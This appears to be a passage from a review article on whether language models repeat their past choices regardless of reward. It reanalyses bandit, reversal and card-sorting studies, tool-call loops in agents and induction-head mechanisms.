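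All three models repeated their choice after more than 93% of wins. DeepSeek repeated its choice almost as often after losses, which reduced its wins. Choosing at random would win 125 times on average, since the two options' win probabilities always average 50%, and DeepSeek won less often than that on both schedules. Persistence lowers the score in this task because a state ends sooner when the player settles on the target option.

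Perseveration length, the number of consecutive trials after a change on which the player keeps choosing the old favourite, may include correct choices. A state lasts at most 16 trials, so DeepSeek's averages are possible only if the count continues into the next state, where the old favourite may be the better option again. On the random schedule, a quarter of the states with a clear favourite have the same favourite as the previous such state, with only the 50/50 state in between. If the measure includes those cases, some of the perseveration counted on that schedule consists of correct choices. This could help explain why all three models persevered longer on the random schedule but lost less by doing so, which Wang and colleagues present as a dissociation.

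The fitted model has separate learning rates for wins and losses and no perseveration term. It codes a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and both Q-values start at zero. For an option that wins half the time, the settling value derived earlier becomes

settling value = (a+ − a−) / (a+ + a−)

Multiplying the settling value by the inverse temperature gives the bonus that the unequal learning rates add to a repeated choice when the other option's value stays at zero. Wang and colleagues did not make this calculation. For DeepSeek on the random schedule, the rates are 0.143 and 0.030, so the settling value is 0.65. With an inverse temperature of 7.5, the bonus is 4.9 log-odds, enough for the model to repeat a choice 99% of the time even when both options pay the same on average.

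The researchers also fitted a version with counterfactual updating, which moves the unchosen option's value towards the opposite outcome after each choice's outcome. This makes sense when one option tends to be good while the other is bad. At a win rate of one half, the two options then settle at equal and opposite values, so the bonus is twice the settling value times the inverse temperature. The last two columns give the implied bonus under each version.

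| Player and schedule | Learning rate, wins | Learning rate, losses | β | Implied bonus | Implied bonus, counterfactual version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, fixed | 0.42 | 0.03 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, random | 0.14 | 0.03 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, fixed | 0.25 | 0.26 | 7.4 | −0.1 | 4.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, random | 0.25 | 0.26 | 8.5 | −0.1 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.2, fixed | 0.20 | 0.12 | 5.9 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
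| GPT-5.2, random | 0.18 | 0.11 | 7.0 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The learning rates and inverse temperatures in the table come from the version without counterfactual updating. They are group averages, and some are imprecise. For example, DeepSeek's learning rate for wins on the random schedule has a mean of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.09.

DeepSeek is the best candidate for a model that repeats its choices regardless of outcome. It won only a third of its trials on the fixed schedule, so if the learning rates for wins and losses had been equal, the value of a repeated choice would usually have become negative and the fitted model would have predicted a switch. But DeepSeek stayed after 96% of losses, so the fitted learning rate for losses had to be close to zero. A player that ignored all outcomes would produce the same result, but so would one that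 learned from wins and disregarded losses, which is how Wang and colleagues describe DeepSeek.

The other two models show why the implied bonus is inconclusive. Gemini and GPT-5.2 behaved almost identically on every measure in the behavioural table, yet the simpler version implies a bonus of 1.6 or 1.7 for GPT-5.2 and none for Gemini. It fits Gemini's persistence with a higher inverse temperature instead. With counterfactual updating, Gemini's learning rates become unequal too, and its implied bonus is as large as DeepSeek's.

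In that second version, if a player's choices did not depend on outcomes, its average Q-values would follow nearly the same path as a choice trace. Wang and colleagues interpret the counterfactual updating as suppression of the rejected option and compare it to confirmation bias. But updating the unchosen option this way is also good inference in a task where the two options usually have opposite payoffs, and a player that did so would be learning.

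The implied bonus describes only the average effect of the learning rates, and group averages don't show how each choice depended on the wins and losses before it. To find out how much of the asymmetry is real, researchers would need to refit the trial-by-trial data with a model that includes a perseveration term, preferably a gradual choice trace.

### Other reports of asymmetric learning

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) first claimed that language models learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones, in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*. They had Claude 1.3 play slot machines in four imaginary casinos, 24 visits to each, at temperature zero. In 50 simulated sessions, the average learning rate was 0.87 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.10 for worse ones. The learning model with unequal rates fitted clearly better than the one with equal rates,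 but neither had a term for past choices.

Such a large asymmetry can account for a lot of repetition. One casino had two machines that each paid 50 cents a quarter of the time, or 12.5 cents on average. At the fitted rates, the estimated value of a machine that Claude kept playing would settle at about 37 cents. The untried machine starts at about 25 cents, so the fitted player would tend to stay even though its machine usually paid nothing. The deterministic decoding adds to the ambiguity.

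Schubert and colleagues then showed Claude the outcomes of both machines. The learning rates fitted to Claude's choices showed a confirmation bias, but this is also the design in which a tendency to repeat choices looks most like biased learning.

In one control, Schubert and colleagues mixed Claude's own choices with outcomes from "someone else", who played both machines equally often. For Claude's own choices, the learning rates were 0.35 after good outcomes and 0.08 after bad ones. For the other player's choices, a single learning rate was enough. They conclude that the asymmetry depends on agency. But a tendency to repeat one's own choices predicts the same result, because that tendency can appear in the fit as asymmetric learning rates only for outcomes that follow one's own choices.

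The control is evidence against a simpler kind of repetition, in which Claude favours any machine that the history mentions. If Claude did this, it should also have favoured the machines the other player chose, and the fit should have shown an asymmetry for those choices too. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that another process could explain the learning rates, but add that experiments with people have not yet supported such an alternative.

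Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, found the same asymmetry in a broader set of tests. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral five bandit tasks that always showed the outcomes of every option. With the standard prompt, the average learning rate was 0.48 for outcomes that confirmed the choice and 0.17 for those that did not. The fit also included a preference of about 1.2 in log-odds for whichever option the prompt listed first. The researchers shuffled the order on every trial, so this term measures a position effect and cannot account for a tendency to repeat an option.

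The missing choice history also matters for interpreting the study's main finding. After training on fixed pairs, the models chose between options from different pairs, and often took one that had been the better of its pair even when the alternative paid more. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to relative value, meaning that the models judged each outcome against the other in its pair. But a model will usually have chosen the better option of a pair more often, so a slow choice trace would favour that option too.

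The researchers noticed part of this problem. They explain that a model without relative values reproduced some of the effect because higher confirmatory learning rates make it repeat earlier choices, but it could not reproduce the full effect. Wording that explicitly compared the two outcomes also raised the rate of choosing the relatively better option from 70% to 83%, while accuracy in training rose less, from 75% to 82%. Relative value therefore probably has some influence of its own.

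More recent fits still do not model repetition. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with people on the Iowa Gambling Task. Its learning model has parameters for learning rate, choice consistency, outcome sensitivity and loss aversion. All five language models had higher learning rates and more consistent choices than people, but unmodelled repetition can raise the consistency estimate.

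In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used a task in which players sample buttons to find the biased one and then name it. Sampling earns nothing, so rewards cannot explain why a player samples the same button again. The researchers describe each player with parameters for memory, strategy, choice bias and awareness of blocked buttons, but include no separate parameter for repeating the last choice.

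| Study | How the model learns | Term for past choices |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Fixed rule, with no free learning rate | Stickiness, last choice only |
| Wang and colleagues, stationary bandit | One learning rate | None |
| Wang and colleagues, reversal task | Separate rates for wins and losses | None |
| Schubert and colleagues | Up to four learning rates | None |
| Hayes and colleagues | Confirmatory and disconfirmatory rates | None, but a first-position bias |
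| Li and colleagues, gambling task | One learning rate | None |
| Guiomar and colleagues | Evidence about a hidden button | None named |

None of these studies fitted a hybrid model. Only one included a perseveration term, and it did not estimate learning rates. It is therefore unknown whether the unequal learning rates found in language models would persist after controlling for choice history, as they partly do in people.

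### Perseverative errors in card sorting

Li and colleagues also gave their five models the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, a standard test of mental flexibility. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which rule applies. After eight correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. A perseverative error is a wrong match that follows the old rule, and the researchers count other mistakes as non-perseverative.

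GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all made more perseverative than non-perseverative errors. DeepSeek-R1 and the 120 human participants showed the opposite pattern. Those four models also made more correct matches than people did, so their error pattern may not mean that they tend to keep using old rules.

The apparent conflict disappears when we count an ideal player's errors. Even such a player makes one perseverative error at each rule change, because only that error reveals the change. If each card matches on only one attribute, two candidate rules then remain, and the player guesses wrong half the time, which adds half a non-perseverative error on average. An ideal player would therefore make twice as many perseverative errors as non-perseverative ones. People reverse the ratio because they make more random mistakes. The number of perseverative errors per rule change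 would be more informative than the ratio.

These errors also differ from choice perseveration in bandit tasks, because the item to match changes from round to round, so following the same rule usually means choosing a different card. Nor do the fitted parameters suggest repetition regardless of outcome, since all five models were more sensitive than people to negative feedback.

### Good predictions from the wrong model

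Both learning models and repetition models may predict choices well and still describe them wrongly. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) illustrates this in an evaluation of Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers simulated a Q-learner in a reversal task and fitted its choices with a model that only repeats its last choice with some fixed probability. The repetition model predicted the learner's next choice reasonably well, but when it generated its own choices, it picked an arm at random and kept repeating it, unable to detect a reversal.

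Past choices predict well because they carry information about past rewards. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, measured how much they help by simulating players in a four-armed bandit with drifting payoffs. In one condition, the players followed their learned values and had no separate tendency to repeat choices. Xie trained a version of Llama 3.1 to predict their choices, either from past choices and rewards or from past choices alone. The model gave the choice the player made a typical probability (converted from log-likelihoods) of 0.68 with rewards and 0.62 without them, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

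A player's choices can therefore be highly predictable from its earlier ones even when rewards drive every choice. Xie also replaced each player's reward history with another player's. This raised the prediction error of the version trained with rewards by 0.19, and that of the rule that had generated the choices by 2.07. A predictor's weak response to rewards is thus poor evidence that the player ignored them. Xie's language model was predicting simulated players' choices, not making its own, but the same caution applies to inferring perseveration from how well past choices predict the next one.

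Simulating choices from a fitted model is a stricter test of it, and models fitted to language models' choices can fail. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), players repeatedly decided whether to work. Two groups of language-model agents almost never chose to work, but simulations of the learning model fitted to their choices gradually shifted towards working. The agents within each group also behaved so similarly that their parameter estimates hardly varied, and the researchers considered the parameters interpretable only for people.

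*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) compared language models with people on four choice tasks. Overall choice rates showed similar biases in both groups, but the models' choices depended on recent events in a very different way. A fit can therefore match how often a model chose each option and still fail to reproduce when it stayed and when it switched, so testing the fit on repetition requires checking the stays and switches as well.

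## Repetition measured with histories written by the experimenter

When κ is fitted to choices that the language model made itself, two successive choices may match because both come from a preference that the fitted model doesn't capture. A language model with no stickiness could therefore get a positive κ. If the experimenter writes the history instead, the past actions carry no information about what the language model prefers or has learned, so any effect they have on its next choice is an effect of the text in its context.

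Histories written by the experimenter still leave some ambiguity. A record of a player choosing the same button fifty times could suggest that the button is good, even if the listed rewards are low. A language model may also treat choices attributed to itself differently from those of another player, as in the casino experiment by Schubert and colleagues. But the experimenter knows exactly how two histories differ and doesn't have to infer it from a fit.

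Researchers have applied this method to bandit choices and to the commands that agents send to software. Including an action in the context made the model far more likely to repeat it in some experiments and far less likely in others.

### Frequency bias in Gemma 2

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, on a bandit with ten coloured buttons. They first used a random player to produce a history of two to ten rounds. They then repeated its last action up to 100 times and recorded the probability the model gave each button.

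They sorted the model's choices into three groups: the frequent action (the one that occurred most often in the history), the greedy action (the one with the best results so far), and all others. An action that was both frequent and greedy counted as greedy, so for every choice in the frequent group, another button had better results.

The model with 2 billion parameters (2B) chose the frequent action 96% of the time and became more certain of it as repetitions increased. The 27B model chose it only 14% of the time and became less certain as repetitions increased. Random choice among ten buttons would give at most about 10%. The history raised the log-odds of the frequent action above chance by about 5.4 in the 2B model and about 0.4 in the 27B model. Schmied and colleagues do not calculate these log-odds.

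This is good evidence that the 2B model repeats actions from the history regardless of reward, but not that it counts them. The repeated action was always the latest one as well as the most frequent, so a stickiness term or a choice trace would predict the same result.

The 27B model did not choose well either, because it stayed greedy. In its own 50-round games, reasoning step by step, it tried only about 65% of the ten buttons. Schmied and colleagues also asked it to compute the UCB algorithm's scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of cases, but even then it took the best button it had already tried 58% of the time and the one UCB recommended only 21% of the time. Greediness could therefore produce long runs of the same choice in this model's own games, even with little frequency bias.

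The researchers then trained the 2B model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the payoffs that followed its reasoning. For histories with up to ten repetitions, the share of frequent choices fell from 70% to 35%, while "other" choices rose from 8% to 35% and greedy choices rose only from 22% to 30%. The model thus mostly replaced frequent choices with buttons that were neither frequent nor the best so far. Because the histories were short, many of these buttons may have been untried, so the change could be exploration. The training reduced the bias but did not remove it, as the model still often chose the frequent action after many repetitions.

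### Failed actions in small models

Agents act by sending software short commands called tool calls, for example to look up a contact. When a call fails, the software running the agent usually leaves the call in the transcript, adds the error message and prompts the model to continue. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured whether this record makes the model less likely to repeat the failed call, as intended.

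The study covers six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. In one environment they made tool calls in a simulated office, and in the other they repaired short Python programs. Gumaan created each failing action by altering a correct one, for example by dropping an argument or misspelling a tool's name, so that every model faced the same mistakes. The main measure is the corrective gain:

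corrective gain = ln P(failed action | context before the attempt) − ln P(failed action | context with the attempt and its error)

A positive gain means that the record made the failed action less likely, and a negative gain means that it made the action more likely. To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement, which confirms the call without revealing whether it worked. This splits the change into two parts:

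copy part = ln P(action | attempt and neutral reply) − ln P(action | context before the attempt)

meaning part = ln P(action | attempt and error) − ln P(action | attempt and neutral reply)

−corrective gain = copy part + meaning part

The copy part is the effect of having the action in the transcript. The meaning part is the further effect of showing that the action failed, and it should be negative if the model uses the error. The next table gives the results for tool calls in nats (natural-log units). The repeat probability is the failed call's share of the probability among four candidates (the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls). The last column gives the share of cases in which the model would repeat the failed call token for token at temperature zero.

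| Model | Corrective gain | Copy part | Meaning part | Repeat probability, before → after | Exact repeats after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.9 | 21.7 | 2.2 | 0.14 → 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.6 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 0.12 → 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 0.01 → 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.5 | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.4 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0% |
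| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 | 0.05 → 0.48 | 27% |

The average repeat probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The copy part accounts for 83% of the average change. The meaning part has the wrong sign, because the error message raised the probability of the failed call slightly further. Gumaan suggests that this happens because the message names the tool and the argument again. In program repair, however, the error pushed the models slightly away from the failed program. The corrective gain was about −1 nat per token in both environments, equivalent to multiplying the odds of each token by 2.8.

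Copying also raised the probability of the correct call, which shares most of its tokens with the failed one. But the correct call's log-probability rose by only 4.3 nats on average, so its lead over the failed call shrank by 13.1 nats.

Gumaan also told the models that the same call had succeeded. The call's log-probability then rose by about 16.6 nats on average, according to the published figures, compared with 17.4 after a failure. The outcome made little difference, which fits the definition of perseveration. The test differs somewhat from comparing a win with a loss in a bandit, because an agent should usually move on after a successful call too.

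The change in behaviour varied much more across models than the change in log-probability did. Exact repeats rose from 0% to 19% on average, but nearly all of them came from the three SmolLM2 models. Qwen3-0.6B had the second-largest negative gain and never repeated the call exactly. A call that starts out very unlikely can remain so even after a large increase in its log-probability.

### Changes to the transcript

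If copying causes the repetition, removing the failed call should reduce it a lot, while rewriting the error message should have little effect. Gumaan tested this on two of the models, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table shows how each change to the standard record altered the log-probability of repeating the failed call.

| Change to the standard record | Effect, in nats |
|---|---|
| Shorter error message | −0.3, could be chance |
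| Longer message with a hint | −0.2, could be chance |
| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.1, could be chance |
| Failure placed earlier in the transcript | −0.9 |
| Error message that quotes the failed call | +0.7 |
| Same call fails twice | +3.3 |
| Same call fails three times | +4.0 |
| Description of the error instead of the call | −16.4 |
| Bare note that an attempt failed | −18.6 |

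Across all six models, the description removed 76% of the effect. The bare note worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the call rather than from explaining the error better. The effect of further failures levelled off quickly, as a choice trace does when it approaches its maximum. Some of this levelling off is unavoidable because a log-probability cannot rise above zero.

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 tasks at temperature zero, with up to six steps per task, so the failed calls were the model's own. A further remedy blocked the model from generating any call that had already failed.

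| What the model sees | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failed call | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard record | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Standard record and instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Description of the error | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Failed call deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Standard record and block | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description and block | 33% | 7% | 4% |

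The block clearly reduced repetition. The description alone also appeared to reduce it, but this result was less certain. Neither remedy increased the number of tasks solved. The instruction had no reliable effect on repetition but increased the number of tasks solved, and Gumaan leaves the reason open.

Deleting the failed call was the worst option because it restored the context in which the model had made the mistake, and at temperature zero the same context always gives the same answer. In free play, the model therefore repeated itself much less with the failed call in its transcript than without it. The failures that Gumaan wrote had the opposite effect. The free-play result resembles the main finding of a study of a larger model.

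### Completed actions in Qwen3-8B

In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied loops, which they define as an agent repeating a tool call and getting exactly the same result. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, worked on CodeGym, a set of coding problems that agents solve through many tool calls. The software summarised older steps once the history exceeded 4,096 tokens.

The researchers took the first loop from each of 150 tasks and reconstructed what the agent had seen. They prepared several versions of the history and sampled the next action eight times from each, at temperature 0.7. They did the same at 80 "retry points", where the same call had returned a different result earlier, so repeating it was reasonable. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B issued the call in question.

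| Version of the history | Looping points | Retry points |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call was first made | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| Same, with a note that the agent proposed the call | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| Same, with the result the call would return | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| Immediately after the call was made | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Full history, including the call | 16.5% | 51.7% |
| Full history, with the call deleted | 53.3% | 64.8% |

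Mentioning the call as a proposal had no effect, even though this also put the call in the context. A record that the agent had made the call reduced the rate from 73.7% to 16.5%, but the task had also moved on between those two histories. The last two rows give a cleaner comparison, with a reduction from 53.3% to 16.5%, or about 1.8 in log-odds.

The record had a much weaker effect at the retry points. Qwen3-8B repeated calls more often where a new result was plausible. A constant stickiness bonus, positive or negative, cannot explain this difference. The low repetition rate at the looping points is better described as detecting finished work than as alternation. In a bandit, by contrast, every choice brings a new outcome, so repeating an action is never redundant in this sense.

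The wording of the record also had little effect. At another 150 looping points, Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 15.3% of samples when the record was verbatim, 17.6% when a single line stated the action and its result, and 43.3% when the researchers deleted the record. Gumaan's copying account would predict more repetition with the verbatim text than with the single line, at least if that line did not reproduce the whole call.

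### Why the results differ

Gumaan measured repetition mostly with log-probabilities, while Chen, Singh and colleagues used sampled actions. This difference does not explain their opposite results. A reduction from 73.7% to 16.5% corresponds to a corrective gain of about +1.5 nats when converted from the average rates, whereas Gumaan's gains were negative for every model. The measure does affect which changes are visible. If a call's probability rises from one in a hundred million to one in ten thousand, its log-probability increases by 9 nats, but eight samples would almost certainly not include the call.

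The action's initial probability explains much more. Gumaan made the failing calls by altering correct ones, and the models would rarely have written them. The published average rise in log-probability is 17.4 nats. Since a log-probability cannot exceed zero, a call can rise by that much only if it started with a probability below about 3 in 100 million. In *DeLoop*, the agent had just chosen the calls itself, so they started at around 70%.

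*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) tests this explanation with 2,079 failed moves in games, some supplied by the researchers and others proposed by the models. After a record of their failure, moves with an initial probability below 1% became more likely by 2.6 nats per token, while those that started above 30% became less likely by 1.7. At temperature zero, the models would have chosen the moves they had proposed themselves in 66% of cases before the attempt and 32% after it.

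Across all the moves, a move's log-probability after the failure depended only weakly on its log-probability before, with a slope of 0.18. The slope would be 1 if the record shifted every move's log-probability equally. Almost any change to the context would disturb the original ranking somewhat and reduce the slope, so copying may not explain all of the difference. Even so, the results contradict Gumaan's expectation that the problem is most dangerous when the failed action was already plausible.

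Replacing the failed action with a description may not reduce repetition when the model itself proposed the action. For such moves, the repeat rate was 36% with a description and 32% with the verbatim record. Removing the text of an action seems to help most when the model would not have produced that action anyway.

Whether an action failed or was completed makes little difference. In Gumaan's experiment, a report of success raised the probability of repeating an action almost as much as a report of failure. In *DeLoop*, the completed call had usually returned something useful, so the agent had a reason to do something else. But this cannot explain why, in the game study, failed moves that started out likely also became less likely.

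The difference is not mainly due to selecting points where the agent had repeated itself, either. Chen, Singh and colleagues also fixed 300 decision points before running the model, without requiring a loop. At these points, Qwen3-8B repeated its most recent completed call in 3.3% of samples with the record present and 48.8% with it deleted, a larger difference than at the looping points. The agent had still chosen these calls itself, so the results do not rule out a strong copying effect for actions it would not have chosen.

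Model size remains a plausible factor. Qwen3-8B is almost five times as large as Gumaan's largest model, and within the SmolLM2 family the corrective gain per token weakened from −1.21 to −0.71 as the models grew. Gumaan fitted a line that reaches zero at 38 billion parameters, but advises against relying on that figure, because leaving out a single model can move it to anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. Schmied and colleagues give better evidence for size, since their 2B and 27B models differed greatly when given the same kind of history. But a record can reduce repetition even in a small model, as it did for the 0.5B model in Gumaan's free-play test.

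Putting unlikely completed actions into Qwen3-8B's history would test the two explanations directly. If starting probability matters most, adding those actions to the history should make them more likely. In a two-armed bandit, both options usually have a substantial probability before any choice, so neither Gumaan's 17 nats nor the reduction in *DeLoop* can be used to estimate a bandit player's stickiness bonus.

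### Larger and newer models

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six recent models with and without a record of their own earlier choices. Each model was told to choose between two actions with stated probabilities, ten times in a row. When both probabilities were one half and the record was visible, five of the models alternated strongly, switching on 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, whereas independent choices would switch half the time. Their log-odds of repeating were between −1.4 and −4.6.

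Nemotron was the exception, switching on 41% of decisions. This does not establish perseveration, because Nemotron chose one of the actions 65% of the time. A player that made each choice independently with that preference would switch on about 46% of decisions, and on fewer if the preference varied between sequences.

The instructions probably explain the alternation. Switching every time is an easy way to use both actions equally often, and all 48 sequences from Gemma 4 contained exactly five of each. When the stated probabilities were unequal, most of the models chose one action almost every time. A record of earlier choices can therefore lead a current model to alternate, depending on the task. These results do not show what the same models would do if the actions gave rewards.

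*History Anchors* (2026) gives 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, histories written by the experimenter to study how prior behaviour steers them toward unsafe actions. One version of the prompt instructs the model to stay consistent with the history, so a model that repeats earlier actions could just be following the instruction. The version without this instruction is more relevant to perseveration. Neither version shows rewards, so the design cannot test whether a model would repeat an action after it led to a low reward.

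*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) removed earlier candidates and their results from an agent's prompt, though the agent could still learn from the data through a statistical tool. Without the history, the agent no longer stayed close to candidates it had already tested, and it accepted about as much uncertainty as Thompson sampling. Because both actions and outcomes were removed, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of past choices. It also concerns similarity to earlier candidates rather than exact repetition.

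Errors in a written history can also lead to new errors that aren't exact copies. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Sinha and colleagues found that errors in the history caused further errors in Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, regardless of size. Letting the models think before answering removed the effect. The small models' copying and the newer models' alternation may therefore depend on whether a model reasons first.

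Exact repetition is still common in larger models when they act freely. With their full history available, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 21% of CodeGym tasks, Gemini 3.1 Flash in 40% and Qwen3-32B in 26%. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical tool call in 30% to 45% of tasks on two benchmarks when it planned one step at a time. The rates fell to 2% and 6% when it planned the whole sequence in advance. The models produced these histories themselves, so a loop may come from copying an earlier action or from reaching the same conclusion again.

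### Training and context remedies

Chen, Singh and colleagues tried to stop loops by training the model on its own mistakes. They paired each looping call with the first later action that broke the loop, then used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer the action that broke the loop. Making these pairs doesn't require knowing whether the agent solved the task. The table compares this training with other remedies for Qwen3-8B, all with summarised histories.

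| Remedy | Tasks with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| List of past actions in the summary | 62.7% | 23.3% |
| Reminder when the agent is stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.7 | 63.3% | 29.3% |
| Penalty on repeated tokens | 65.7% | 29.0% |
| Imitating only the later action | 37.7% | 21.3% |
| Training on both actions | 6.1% | 25.9% |

Training on random pairs of actions from the same runs did not reduce loops, so the choice of pairs matters. Blocking repeated calls stopped most of them from running, but the agent still proposed a repeated call in 71% of tasks, about as often as without the block. After training, it proposed one in 14% of tasks.

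Part of the improvement comes from the trained model stopping sooner. At points where the untrained model had looped, the trained model ended the task 24% of the time, up from 4%, and the average task took 4.7 steps instead of 15. But repetition also fell within the same stage of a task, from 22% to 4% for steps five to nine. The same training raised the share of tasks solved by about seven percentage points in the larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

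The training made the model less likely to repeat calls in general, not just useless ones. At the retry points, where repeating was reasonable, the trained model repeated the call in 36% of samples, down from 52% before training. The reduction was proportionally larger at the looping points.

Shortening the context can help or hurt, depending on whether the task requires the older turns. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that agents in identical states imitate their earlier responses more when the context is longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns reduced the spread of errors in a task that did not depend on older turns. On CodeGym, where the agent has to remember what it has already done, removing older history raised the share of tasks with a loop from 29% to 65%.

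## Copying mechanisms as a possible cause

If a record of earlier choices can make a language model more likely to repeat them regardless of reward, some part of the model must carry those choices into its next answer. The best-studied candidate is the induction head, a component that continues a pattern by copying what followed it before. Frequency bias, the choice trace and the stickiness term can all be derived from such a head. The link is still a hypothesis, because no published study appears to have removed induction heads from a language model during a bandit task.

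### The induction circuit on a bandit transcript

Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the context and update it layer by layer. Attention heads move information between tokens. For the current token, a head scores every token so far, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds a weighted average of the information at those tokens to the current vector. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The difference between two tokens' logits is their log-odds, so when a head adds to one token's logit, it adds the same amount to the log-odds of that token over the other.

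Suppose a bandit prompt reads "choice=A reward=1, choice=B reward=0, choice=", and that "choice=" is a single token. Two heads in different layers can then work together:

- A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, copies information about each token into the token after it. The A and the B in the transcript now carry a trace of the "choice=" that preceded them.
- The induction head, in a later layer, starts from the final "choice=" and attends to tokens that carry a matching trace. These are the earlier A and B, and the head raises their logits.

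In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). They also propose that similar circuits perform a "fuzzy" version, in which the two contexts only have to be similar. This matters for bandit tasks because their prompts rarely repeat a whole line exactly.

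The evidence that these heads account for much of learning from context is causal in small models but mostly correlational in large ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the two-head circuit as sufficient in a two-layer model but the mechanism in larger models as more complex.

### From attention weights to fitted terms

Consider a head that attends only to past choices and copies each one in proportion to its attention. Let w be the weight on a given past choice, and g the amount that full attention to A would add to the log-odds of A. The head then contributes

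log-odds added to A = g × sum over past trials of w × [A chosen − B chosen]

This is the choice part of the regression on past trials, with b = g × w. The head's attention pattern therefore determines which perseveration term a fit would yield. This derivation does not appear in the cited studies.

| Attention to past choices | Weight b on the choice made j trials ago | Term it produces |
|---|---|---|
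| Equal for all n choices | g / n | Frequency bias |
| Smaller by a constant factor for each step back | g × τ × (1 − τ)^(j−1), in a long history | Choice trace with φ = g |
| Only the last choice | g for the last choice, 0 for the others | Stickiness term with κ = g |

For the earlier record of six choices of A followed by two of B, a head with g = 2 adds 1.0 to the log-odds of A if it attends equally to all eight choices, subtracts about 0.16 if its attention decays with τ = 0.3, and subtracts 2 if it attends only to the last choice. Ordinary attention can produce this decay because its weights depend exponentially on the scores, so a score that drops by 0.36 for each trial further back gives τ = 0.3.

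The head differs from the choice trace because its attention weights always add up to 1. After a single choice of A, all of its attention goes to that choice, so it adds the full g at once and adds no more as the run continues. A choice trace instead starts at φ × τ and builds up. A head this simple could not explain the growing commitment to one planet in the stationary bandit.

The bonus can grow with the length of the run if some attention goes to a neutral token. Many models place a special token at the beginning of the text, and heads often attend to it when no other token matches. If this token attracts as much attention as four past choices, a run of n choices of A adds a bonus of g × n / (n + 4). The bonus is 20% of g after one choice, 50% after four and 80% after sixteen.

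D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show that a neutral token can have this effect in trained transformers. They used sequences in which the probability of each token depends on the few tokens before it, and proved that a two-layer induction circuit can compute

P(next token is m) = [constant + weighted count of m] / [total over all tokens]

The count includes every earlier occurrence of m, each with a weight that grows exponentially with the number of preceding tokens that match the current context. The constant comes from the beginning-of-text token and acts like a few imaginary observations of every token. This calculation resembles the smoothed n-gram estimators of older language models, which also predicted the next token by counting what had followed similar contexts. The attention patterns in the trained transformers matched the prediction.

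In a bandit transcript where only "choice=" has to match, the formula reduces to

log-odds of A = ln { [count of A + c] / [count of B + c] }

where c is the constant in units of observations. With c = 1, one choice of A gives log-odds of 0.69, four give 1.61 and sixteen give 2.83. Repetition thus strengthens itself, but more slowly as the run grows. Unlike a choice trace, this bonus has no maximum. The difference arises because the circuit in the proof outputs a probability directly, whereas a head in a language model adds to logits.

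The result supports frequency bias better than it supports a choice trace. In the proof, the induction head weights all past positions equally, so a choice from fifty trials ago counts as much as the last one. A choice trace would require attention that favours recent choices, which remains an assumption. The trained transformers were also small and were given only artificial sequences, so the result shows what induction circuits can learn to compute but doesn't establish what they do in a bandit task.

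### Repetition in ordinary text

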